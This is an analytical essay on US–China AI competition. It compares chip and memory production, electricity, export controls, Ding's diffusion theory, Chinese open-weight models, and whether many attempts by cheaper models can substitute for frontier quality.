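Forecasts of Chinese chip production have been wrong before. In 2025 the US Department of Commerce expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the CloudMatrix comparison, put Huawei's shipments alone at 805,000, about four times as many, and Epoch's estimate is almost the same. McGuire had tested his argument against a figure of 800,000 for Huawei, which he considered very aggressive. His conclusion still holds at that figure, because 800,000 chips came to only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power.

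Epoch expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to expand HBM production very quickly, but Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia if it relied on Chinese HBM alone. In 2026, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM and would get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total advantage of nearly 200 to 1. By 2028, the memory gap should shrink to 11 to 1, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to about 9 to 1 as its chips improve, leaving a total advantage of roughly 100 to 1.

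That second shortage comes from the chip factories. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine patterns with older equipment in repeated passes, which raises costs and produces more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking layers of logic, but its AI chips will not use the technique until 2030, and Nvidia should be stacking much denser layers by 2028.

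Epoch also tried assumptions that favour Huawei. In one scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories can supply in 2028, at an implausible cost of more than $40 billion, and reaches 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. In another, China's memory industry grows faster than most analysts expect, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year by 2030, a huge increase but still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Forecasts this far ahead could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the error would have to be much larger to change who leads.

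The shortage already shows in individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large complex in Inner Mongolia, which analysts track through satellite images of its cooling equipment. Construction began in October 2023, and by August 2026 the site held an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. DeepSeek is building a much larger site in the same region, which TechNode (2026) reports would eventually draw power on the scale of a gigawatt. The company plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there, which would fill only part of the site but amount to half of all the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. The timing depends on how many Huawei can produce. DeepSeek wants the chips for inference and has no current plans to train models on them.

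### Electricity

China is behind the United States in chips but ahead in electricity. Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China will have enough spare power for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice the American figure and more than the combined figure for the United States and its partners. The estimate covers power that China could supply at a reasonable price after meeting its other needs, not what it plans to build. Much of the power would come from coal plants that now run less than half the time.

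The lower energy efficiency of Chinese chips would cancel much of this advantage. Using the CloudMatrix comparison, Goujon and colleagues assume that Chinese hardware needs 2.5 times as much energy as American hardware for the same work. Dividing 280 GW by 2.5 gives the equivalent of about 110 GW of power for American hardware, which they think would still be enough for China to match total American compute in 2030.

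The division assumes that the efficiency gap stays where it was in 2025. Nvidia claims that its latest generation of chips does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the one in that comparison. If that is right, and Huawei's efficiency doubled in the same period, the ratio would rise to 6.75 and the 280 GW would be equivalent to about 41 GW. Huawei may do better than that, and Nvidia may be exaggerating, but 110 GW is probably closer to the top of the range than the middle.

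China does not have the chips to use this much power. The Horinger complex supplies 170 megawatts to hardware equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would draw less than 2 gigawatts. Even if Huawei's output in 2030 matched Epoch's optimistic figure, those chips would need less than 40 gigawatts.

The United States has the opposite problem. Goujon and colleagues expect it to struggle to add much power before 2030 beyond what companies already plan. Manufacturers of transformers and gas turbines have long backlogs, new power plants have to wait to connect to the grid, and permits take time. The electricity argument would become much stronger if American firms started leaving chips in warehouses for lack of power, though they could also put the chips in other countries, as some already do. The AI Futures Project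 expects the United States to find enough electricity through 2028, and thinks China's advantage would matter more if the critical advances in AI came in the 2030s.

### Many firms or one project

National totals might be the wrong comparison, because a training run uses the chips that one developer can assemble, and each country's chips are divided among several developers. The AI Futures Project makes this point even though it thinks compute decides almost everything. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15 per cent. But Google, the best-supplied American company, had only about 15 per cent of the world total, OpenAI had between 5 and 10 per cent, and DeepSeek had barely 1 per cent.

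In the group's scenario, China gathers chips that provide 10 per cent of the world's compute into one national project, while American companies keep competing with each other and the largest has 15 to 20 per cent. The American advantage then falls from 5:1 to between 1.5:1 and 2:1. A lead of that size is much easier to overcome with better ideas or a stolen model.

The objection is sound in principle, but the newer figures weaken it. If China holds 8 to 10 per cent of world compute and pools two-thirds of it, as in the scenario, the national project gets 5 to 7 per cent. Google alone now owns roughly 25 per cent, by Epoch's estimate. Google also uses its compute to serve advertisers, search users and cloud customers, so its advantage in compute for frontier models is smaller than these figures suggest. However, chips pooled in a Chinese national project cannot serve the factories and offices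 where Beijing also wants to use AI. The comparison also assumes that the United States would not pool its own chips in response.

A change in American policy could revive the objection. McGuire considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200s, which are more powerful than any chip Washington had previously allowed it to sell there. If four Chinese technology companies divided them equally, each would get 750,000. A company that put all its chips in one data centre would have a site almost three times as powerful as the largest in the world when he was writing, in late 2025. The record has since been doubling every seven months, by Epoch AI's count, but a site with 750,000 H200s would still be formidable.

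### Export controls and self-sufficiency

Much of the American lead depends on export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales to China of AI chips that match or exceed Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. Other rules stop Chinese designers from having advanced AI chips made at TSMC, and restrict sales to China of high-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking machines. The controls therefore reduce both the quality and the number of Chinese chips.

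A common complaint about export controls is that they lead China to do without American technology, and there is some evidence for this. Goujon and colleagues report that the Chinese sales of the five leading foreign makers of chipmaking equipment fell at an annual rate of 3 per cent in the seven quarters after the second quarter of 2024, while those of the top five Chinese makers grew by 36 per cent a year. One of the Chinese makers, Naura, has overtaken Tokyo Electron and the American company KLA in the Chinese market. Huawei's software may improve too, because Chinese developers who have to use its chips find faults that Huawei can then fix. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as already running popular models and beginning to train some. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*,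 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese customers, has called the move from Nvidia to Huawei a "horrible outcome" for America.

But it is hard to say how much of this the controls caused. Beijing wants an independent chip industry for its own reasons and is paying for one, most recently with a $47.5 billion state fund. TIME notes that in January 2026, soon after President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, Chinese customs officials were reportedly blocking the chips at the border. This suggests that American rules are not China's only reason for pursuing self-sufficiency. McGuire, however, argues that China's refusal of an earlier, weaker Nvidia chip was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better ones.

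The complaint also fails to distinguish two kinds of control that have opposite effects on Huawei. Refusing to sell finished chips gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, which helps it grow. Refusing to sell lithography machines or HBM makes it harder for Huawei to supply those companies. Washington could in principle sell the chips and withhold the machines and memory. McGuire objects that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029, so weakening Huawei this way would immediately help Chinese AI developers.

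The controls on chipmaking machines also have gaps. Foreign suppliers still have about three-quarters of China's equipment market, and they maintain the machines they have already sold there. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in August 2026, would press allies to stop that maintenance. China could retaliate by restricting the minerals and magnets used in the machines.

Both sides of this argument could be right about different years. The AI Futures Project expects China to mass-produce its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of US export controls stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if the United States enforces them strictly and extends them to more equipment. On that forecast, the controls delay Chinese self-sufficiency even if they also make Beijing want it more. The value of the delay depends on how much AI changes in the meantime.

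## The case that wide use decides

A shortage of chips matters less if a country can get most of the benefit of AI from models that already exist. Some writers think the advantage will go to whichever country puts adequate AI to work in the most factories, offices, hospitals and government departments, even if another country has the best models. On this view, a cheap model somewhat behind the frontier is like the T-34, adequate and easy to field in large numbers.

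Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years in the technology business in the United States and China, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that when good models are cheap and plentiful, the advantage moves from whoever builds the best one to whoever deploys AI most effectively. He observes that no developer stays on top for long and that cheaper models soon come close. He thinks Washington and Silicon Valley are pouring resources into AGI while Chinese companies deploy "good enough" AI at huge scale. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has passed 100 million daily users, and people have downloaded Alibaba's open Qwen models more than 700 million times.

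Unlike tanks, which fighting uses up, AI may help a firm that uses it well to produce more every year. Wide use could therefore enlarge a whole economy, and a larger economy can pay for more of everything, including weapons, though this takes much longer than a war.

### Ding's theory

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, developed the fullest version of this argument in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The argument concerns general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. Ding thinks such a technology shifts power between countries slowly. For decades it does little for productivity, because firms have to reorganise their work around it and find people who understand it. The country that spreads it through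 the most industries then grows faster than its rivals, even if another country invented it.

How fast the technology spreads depends mostly on what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that give a country many competent engineers. In Britain's industrial revolution this meant night lectures at mechanics' institutes, and in the computer age it meant computer science degrees. In an interview with the Swiss bank UBS, he describes the equivalent for AI as a developer who can take an open model, train it further on an industry's data and show how a company could use it. He cares more about the number of such developers than about the skill of the best ones.

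In the older theory, a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry and collecting something like monopoly profits from it. The standard example is the German chemical industry of the late nineteenth century. Ding argues that the United States gained more from chemistry than Germany did, by spreading basic chemical processes across many industries. A New Yorker writer, quoted on the publisher's page for Ding's book, summarizes a related finding that American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars.

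The two theories suggest different policies for AI. If dominating the new industry matters most, a government should protect its leading laboratories and stop their secrets from leaking. If Ding is right, the government should worry more about whether a small manufacturer in the Midwest can hire someone to install the technology.

Ding attributes much of America's rise in the late nineteenth century to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts. American factories relied on the same methods when they outbuilt the Axis in the Second World War, so America's numerical advantage in 1944 may have come from decades of diffusion.

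### The Japanese case

Ding's most useful case for comparing the theories is Japan, where the older theory seems to fail. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding argues that computers spread faster and further through the American economy, which could draw on software engineers from around the world, and that this produced the American productivity boom of the 1990s.

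In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debate the book with Ding. One of them, David Kang, thinks Japan was too small. It had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed much higher output per person to have an economy of the same size, while China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that power depends on both size and efficiency, and that Japan's challenge was real. By his figures, Japanese GDP per person peaked at around 85 per cent of the American level in the early 1990s. Japan's total GDP reached 71 per cent of America's, compared with about 65 per cent for China now.

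But these two figures for Japan cannot come from the same measure. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85 per cent of American output per person would give it a little over 40 per cent of American GDP, not 71 per cent. The 71 per cent figure probably reflects the very strong yen of the period. Kang's objection is therefore stronger than Ding's reply makes it seem. Slow adoption of computers may well have held Japan back, but Japan could have stayed behind the United States without it.

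Daniel Drezner raises the more practical problem that Ding identifies general-purpose technologies in hindsight, while a government has to identify them beforehand and then wait decades for the result. Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his argument concerns long-run economic competition and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. It cannot show, for example, whether a model unusually good at breaking into computers would give its owner an edge next year.

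AI might also shorten the delay that the theory depends on. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask in the same debate whether AI is a special case because it could drive its own diffusion. If AI systems could integrate AI into companies, a country would need fewer trained engineers to spread it, and Ding's main explanation for why some countries adopt faster would be much weaker.

### Is China good at adoption?

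Ding's theory is about mass, yet he expects it to favour the United States. In an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he writes that China is much better at inventing technology than at adopting it. Its businesses have been slow to take up digital factories, smart sensors and industrial software, and it ranked 83rd on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. He also counts far fewer universities able to train AI engineers in China than in the United States. He regards China's impressive high-speed rail and mobile payments as exceptions.

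He compares China with the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country and produced about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. One comparison of countries across nine fields of technology ranked it first in pioneering innovations. But the same comparison ranked it last in adopting them throughout the economy, even though it had built more tanks than Germany during the war.

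Ding still held this view in the 2026 UBS interview, saying it would be "very surprising" for China to lead in the spread of AI. He pointed to China's limited use of cloud computing, its poorly digitised business records and its companies' reluctance to pay for AI subscriptions. He thinks the United States has more room for error, though he worries that the country is wasting it by restricting foreign students and cutting support for universities.

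Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, use the same theory to reach the opposite conclusion. They cite Ding's book approvingly but say that China may be years ahead in deployment. China has 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more, and 260 of its hospitals use DeepSeek's models. Public trust in AI may also help. In a 2025 survey, 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States.

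Their evidence is mostly impressive examples, the kind Ding warns about. They describe Agent Hospital, a project at Tsinghua University, as treating thousands of patients a day with 93 per cent accuracy, but the original system was a simulation in which both the doctors and the patients were AI characters. They say that 40 per cent of American and European firms have built AI into their work but give no comparable figure for China. Some of Ding's evidence, however, is getting old. His index of information technology measures what China had before cheap, capable models existed, and countries sometimes skip a stage, as China did when it went straight from cash to mobile payments.

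### The AI+ policy

The Chinese government is trying to speed up AI adoption. The State Council's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) sets out an "AI+" policy for using AI in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. The council wants new smart devices and AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user) to pass 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Goujon and colleagues give 2029 for the second target, but the official text has 2030.

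The targets are less demanding than they sound. The council's list of smart devices includes connected cars, phones and computers with AI features, household appliances and wearables. Someone who replaces an old phone might count towards the 70 per cent without using AI for anything important. The council does not say whether the percentages refer to people, firms or devices. China could meet the targets with little effect on productivity, or miss them while its factories improved a great deal.

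The practical measures are more informative. The council wants pilot bases where companies can test applications, government purchasing of AI, more tolerance for failed trials, and university credit for students who contribute to open-source software. A later policy, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), calls for 1,000 benchmark manufacturing enterprises. These would be useful as demonstrations, but if Ding is right, China's harder task is spreading their methods to firms that weren't selected.

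### Cheap open-weight models

Cheap open-weight models are the best evidence that adequate AI is spreading. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, Chinese open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai took the top five places by weekly use in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models. The Finnish asset manager Evli, citing Bloomberg, puts the Chinese share of use on OpenRouter at around 20 per cent in June 2025 and 48 per cent a year later.

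Price explains much of this. Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, report that a new DeepSeek model scored one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on a standard index and cost 60 per cent less per task. OpenAI had already cut Luna's price by 80 per cent. If the cost per task fell in proportion to the price, Luna cost about twelve times as much as DeepSeek's model before the cut and two and a half times as much after it. So American developers can compete on price when they have to, but at some cost to their profits.

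OpenRouter ranks models by tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Token counts measure activity, and a model that writes long answers or needs several attempts uses more tokens for the same result. OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* is enthusiastic about the Chinese models but concedes that direct use of ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao far exceeds the traffic on OpenRouter. The ranking also leaves out people who download a model and run it on their own machines, so it probably understates the use of open-weight models.

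A bigger difficulty is that the ranking shows whose models people use, while Ding's theory is about where people use them. Fortune (2026) reports that American startups and some of the largest American companies are quietly adopting Chinese models to control costs. If those companies become more productive, the American economy gains. A cheap Chinese model can therefore help the United States in the diffusion race. Shao and Graylin argue that an American ban on open-weight models would hurt the United States more than China. China may gain a community of foreign developers and influence over technical standards, but not the foreign firms' extra output.

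### Use and revenue

Chinese developers have so far earned little from all this use. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 per cent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Evli puts the figure nearer 1 per cent, but it covers only DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai). Epoch also examines indirect income from cloud services and advertising.

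Models can have a large share of use but a small share of revenue if they are cheap. Graylin says leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as American ones. If Chinese models handled 48 per cent of the tokens on a marketplace at a tenth of the price, they would account for only about 8 per cent of the spending. Their users would keep the difference, so low revenue alone does not show that the models do little good.

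But low revenue matters to developers, who need money for chips, and there are signs that demand inside China is weak. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after China's main AI conference, describes meaningful domestic income from video generation but very little from text and general assistants. Chinese laboratories increasingly rely on foreign customers to grow. This fits Ding's claim that Chinese companies are unwilling to pay for AI, though fierce price competition could also keep domestic revenue low, even if customers found the models very useful.

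American firms pay more, but it is not clear that they have gained much from it either. Klaassen and McDonald cite a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which found that 95 per cent of AI deployments in the United States had no measurable effect on profit or loss. A few very successful projects could outweigh many failures, so that figure does not measure the total effect. Ding would expect disappointing returns at this stage, since electricity took decades to raise productivity. His theory is therefore hard to test in 2026, because the eventual winner and loser could both be seeing disappointing returns. He suggests watching which firms hire people to build AI into their work, and ignoring surveys in which 90 per cent of businesses claim to use it.

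### Robots and devices

China has a stronger position in physical AI, the robots, vehicles and other machines that AI helps to control. Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant in connected devices, and the United States and its partners as dominant in digital applications and services. Graylin puts China's share of the world's new industrial robots at 54 per cent. Klaassen and McDonald count about 105 million manufacturing workers in China and 13 million in the United States.

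Having so many factories helps with design as well as output. A robot maker in one of China's coastal electronics cities can get a new part from a nearby supplier, test it on an assembly line and quickly change the design again. The same suppliers also make parts for drones. However, the number of robots is only a rough guide to AI use, since many industrial robots repeat the same programmed movement without AI.

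Physical AI resembles the war more closely than chatbots do. Every robot needs motors, magnets, batteries and factory time, and it eventually wears out. A competitor who copies its software still has to build the machine. If most of the value of AI comes from machines like these, China's industrial base will be a large advantage, and a small American lead in models may not make up for it.

China would need foreign customers to make full use of this advantage. Goujon and colleagues warn that if the United States and its partners agree on security standards that exclude Chinese connected devices, China could be left with factories it cannot keep busy. China could retaliate by withholding the magnets and batteries that its competitors need for their own robots. Either measure would also hurt the side that took it, and the outcome would depend on how many other countries joined in.

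### Where adequate models fall short

The case for wide use assumes that most tasks do not need the best model. This is probably true if we count tasks. Axios lists routine coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service as work that cheaper models can do. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. An investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' queries.

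Even then, the other 5 per cent could be worth more than the rest. If each of those queries cost 50 times as much as an easy one, they would account for 72 per cent of spending, and companies would pay that only if they thought the better answers were worth it. Goujon and colleagues find firms already dividing their work this way, using cheap models for routine tasks and frontier models for long, complex ones.

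Long tasks are harder because errors accumulate. Suppose one model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent. Few users would notice the difference on a single step. But on a job of 100 steps in which any error ruins the result, the first model succeeds 37 per cent of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times) and the second 90 per cent. This exaggerates the gap, because real systems can catch some of their own mistakes, but it shows how a model can be good enough to answer questions and still be inadequate for long projects.

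Numbers can sometimes make up for this. If the cheaper model tries the same job five times, and its attempts fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is also about 90 per cent. At a fiftieth of the price, that would be a bargain. But repeated attempts by one model tend to share the same mistakes. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, so quantity is a much better substitute for quality in programming, where tests can check the result, than in legal strategy or medical diagnosis, where checking is much harder.

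Whether a model is good enough for security work depends on the opponent. A model that finds most of the flaws in a bank's software is not good enough if an attacker's model finds one that it missed. Epoch AI estimates in *Leading AI companies* that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability, which may be long enough for an attacker to do serious damage. An older model may be adequate for military planning, where one already in service can be more useful than a better one awaiting approval. Graylin cites reports that American planners used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model then 20 months old, for operations in Iran, partly because certifying a newer one can take more than a year.

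AI research is the other main exception, because a better model may help its developers build the next one sooner. A bank can wait half a year for a cheaper system without losing much, but a laboratory that waits may fall further behind. Chinese developers themselves have not settled for adequate models. In July 2026, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, told employees that the company was still pursuing AGI, and Goujon and colleagues say DeepSeek shares this aim.

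## The case that copying removes the tradeoff

Developers in either country can, at least in principle, pursue both the best model and wide use, because software costs almost nothing to copy. Once a developer has trained its best model, it can put it on every suitable chip it has. Wartime tank makers had to choose, because the thousandth Tiger took steel and labour away from simpler tanks just as the first had.

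If this is right, two of the five conditions behind the wartime lesson don't hold for AI models, because making a model better doesn't reduce the number of copies that can be made, and using a model doesn't destroy it. The claim about the number of copies is only partly true, though, because every copy needs hardware to run on.

### Fixed and marginal costs

Much of the cost of a new model comes before anyone uses it. The developer pays for researchers, failed experiments and the training run whether the model has one user or a billion. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an essay on the state of the industry in 2026, describes a cutting-edge model as a multi-billion-dollar project that only five companies have been able to fund, three of them without much success. Copying the finished model is trivial by comparison. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per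 parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Inference is different, because the developer pays for it every time someone uses the model:

average cost per job = (development cost ÷ number of jobs) + inference cost per job

Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and 30 cents to run for each job. Over a billion jobs, the average cost is $5.30 per job. Over 100 billion, it falls to 35 cents, of which only 5 cents is development. So mass can help pay for quality, because a developer with more users can spread the cost of a better model over more jobs.

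Inference costs do not spread in this way. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a developer can use only so much compute per task before the model becomes too expensive to be useful. Most of the expense is hardware. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the owner spreads the construction cost over five years, it makes up about 90 per cent of the yearly total. Renting that much capacity costs $10 billion to $13 billion a year, according to podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*.

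### Losses and replacement

A model does not wear out with use. If a server fails, the operator loses hardware but not the model, as long as another copy exists. Developers therefore do not have to replace lost models the way the German army had to replace 2,000 tanks after Stalingrad. They usually retire a model because they have a better one. An army could likewise copy new software to a whole drone fleet, but it could not upgrade the motors this way. Easy copying also helps thieves, since a rival who obtains the weights can run as many copies as its chips allow.

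Attrition still applies to the hardware. Chips wear out, and a missile could destroy a data centre that took years to build. The weights would survive in a backup, but the side that lost the data centre would run fewer copies until it replaced the chips. In peacetime, ageing seems to matter less than one might expect. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argues on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that an H100 is worth more now than it was three years ago. This may be partly because better models make old chips more productive.

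### "AI employees"

If copying an AI system is free but chips are not, the number of chips a country has determines how many copies it can run. Lennart Heim makes this argument in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), where he suggests thinking of AI systems as virtual employees. He estimates that the United States has roughly ten times as much compute as China, so it can deploy about ten times as many in fields such as drug discovery, logistics and AI research.

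Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but he thought this mattered less than Americans feared. He compared compute to factory equipment to explain how China could do this with so few chips. A firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many units or try out as many new products. Similarly, China can find enough chips for one important training run and then have too few to serve the customers who want to use the model.

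The argument for copying therefore leads Heim back to mass, although "roughly ten times" is a little high. A chart in RAND's commentary gives the United States 77 per cent of total compute and China 12 per cent, a ratio of 6.4 to one. The later customs-based shares of 72 and about 10 per cent give about seven to one, and either ratio would be a large advantage.

A more serious complication is that equal amounts of compute do not support equal numbers of AI employees. An agent working on a long task has to keep a lot of text in memory, so memory and the links between chips matter as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run such agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that one Nvidia GB300 can run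 eight times as many agents as an H200, by Epoch's model. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, provided about 73 per cent of agent capacity in mid-2026 but only half of the arithmetic capacity.

Most Blackwell chips are outside China, so the American advantage in AI employees may be larger than the advantage in compute. However, these figures are modelled, and when Epoch checked them by running Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

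The choice of model makes an even bigger difference. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. Even two billion would be nearly twelve times the highest frontier estimate, a larger multiple than the American advantage in compute. A country with a seventh of its rival's chips could therefore run as many agents by using smaller models, unless the rival did the same. That country would then face the old choice between a few excellent agents and many adequate ones.

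It is also unclear whether these agents count as employees. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Some work is also hard to divide among more workers, and Epoch AI's *The future of AI* identifies this as a possible limit even on millions of automated researchers. The value of a large AI workforce depends heavily on whether making more attempts can compensate for each attempt being less reliable.

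### When numbers can replace quality

In another hypothetical job, with ten steps and less reliable models, any mistake again ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes the job 35 per cent of the time, while one that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time finishes it only 0.6 per cent of the time. A model that is 1.5 times as reliable on each step is therefore 58 times as likely to finish the job.

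But the weaker model can try more than once. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of how training affects repeated attempts, gives the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance that each attempt succeeds. For the weaker model, *p* is about 0.006, so 71 attempts give it the same 35 per cent chance as one attempt by the stronger model.

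| Steps in the job | Stronger model succeeds | Weaker model succeeds | Weaker attempts needed to match one stronger attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 8% | about 11 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.6% | about 71 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.004% | about 3,500 |

Many attempts by a weaker model can therefore replace quality on short jobs, but the cost rises very quickly as jobs get longer. If the weaker model costs a fiftieth as much per attempt as the stronger one, it is cheaper overall only for jobs of up to nine steps.

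*Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) lists peak rates for DeepSeek V4 Pro of $1.32 per million tokens read and $3.96 per million written. At those rates, an attempt that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs 21 cents, so 71 attempts cost about $15. A job twice as long, with each attempt using twice as many tokens, costs about $1,500.

The weaker model does much better if something can check every step, because it then has to repeat only the steps it gets wrong. It needs about 17 tries on average to complete all ten steps, compared with 11 for the stronger model, so the ratio falls from 71 to 1.5. Programmers can sometimes arrange this by running tests after each change. But *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a check that works on finished answers does not necessarily help with partial ones.

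### Why repeated attempts disappoint

The figure of 71 depends on two unsafe assumptions, that attempts are independent and that a perfect verifier recognises success. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) states both in its analysis.

According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), Brown and colleagues showed in 2024 that coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, grows roughly as a power law in the number of attempts at mathematics, programming and formal proofs. But when they had to pick one answer, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, accuracy levelled off well below coverage.

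*TCSAlgBench* (2026) shows that repeated attempts by the same model can be far from independent. It contains 398 research-level challenges in theoretical computer science, and a proof counts if at least two of three verifier votes accept it. At its "xhigh" effort setting, Claude Fable 5 solved 6.8 per cent of the challenges in a single run and 45 of them, or 11 per cent, over ten runs. If it had an independent 6.8 per cent chance on every challenge in every run, it would have solved about half of them over ten runs.

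A model may solve some problems almost every time and others never. Suppose the weaker model in the ten-step example succeeds 60 per cent of the time on one job in a hundred and never on the rest. Its average success rate is still 0.6 per cent, but 71 attempts raise it to only 1 per cent, not 35. Using the extra compute for revision may work better. In the same benchmark, models that revised a proof in response to feedback could do better than models that kept starting again.

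Recognising the right answer is often harder than producing it. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), doubling the number of attempts from 8 to 16 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, from 60 to 69 per cent on a set of hard problems. But the answer the system selected, with help from a trained verifier, was right about 38 per cent of the time in both cases.

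*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that tasks without an automatic check usually need a method such as majority voting. The weaker model here is right only 0.6 per cent of the time, so voting would fail unless its wrong answers were so varied that the right one was still the most common.

Even when a test is good, most of the work it accepts can be wrong if nearly all attempts are bad. Suppose a test accepts every correct job and wrongly accepts 1 per cent of failed ones. Of the work it accepts, 98 per cent is correct for the stronger model but only 38 per cent for the weaker model, which fails far more often. Making more attempts does not improve that figure. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* describes earlier research on programming tests that found the same kind of limit, and found that the best number of attempts is often small. One response is to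 combine several weak verifiers into a better one, as *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) does.

Some work also has consequences that nobody can undo. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tests AI agents on 690 office tasks. The best agent in 2024 completed 43 per cent of them, and Fable 5 now completes 97.7 per cent. By the formula, seven independent attempts by the older agent would match one by Fable 5. But the benchmark also counts harmful side effects, such as an email sent to the wrong person, and success on the seventh attempt would not undo any harm caused by the first six. Repetition is much safer when an agent can work on a private copy and someone can inspect the result before it takes effect.

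### Price per token and price per job

The price of a given level of performance has fallen sharply. *Burning the Bridge* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which found that models matching GPT-3.5 on a standard test cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. An earlier Epoch AI study of six benchmarks found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and that prices for other milestones fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

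More recent estimates of the price per token are much lower. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted posted prices for model quality and found that they fell about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with an uncertainty interval of 10 to 59 per cent. The posted prices of the same models fell only 7 per cent a year. Nearly all of the improvement came from developers releasing better models at similar prices. Quality-adjusted prices did not fall between January and July 2026.

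A low price per token does not guarantee a low price per job, because some models use far more tokens than others. *MALBO* (2025) gives the example of Grok-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had similar token prices but cost $1,888 and $817 respectively to complete the same benchmark. The price per completed job is the one that matters when deciding whether to use many attempts by a weaker model.

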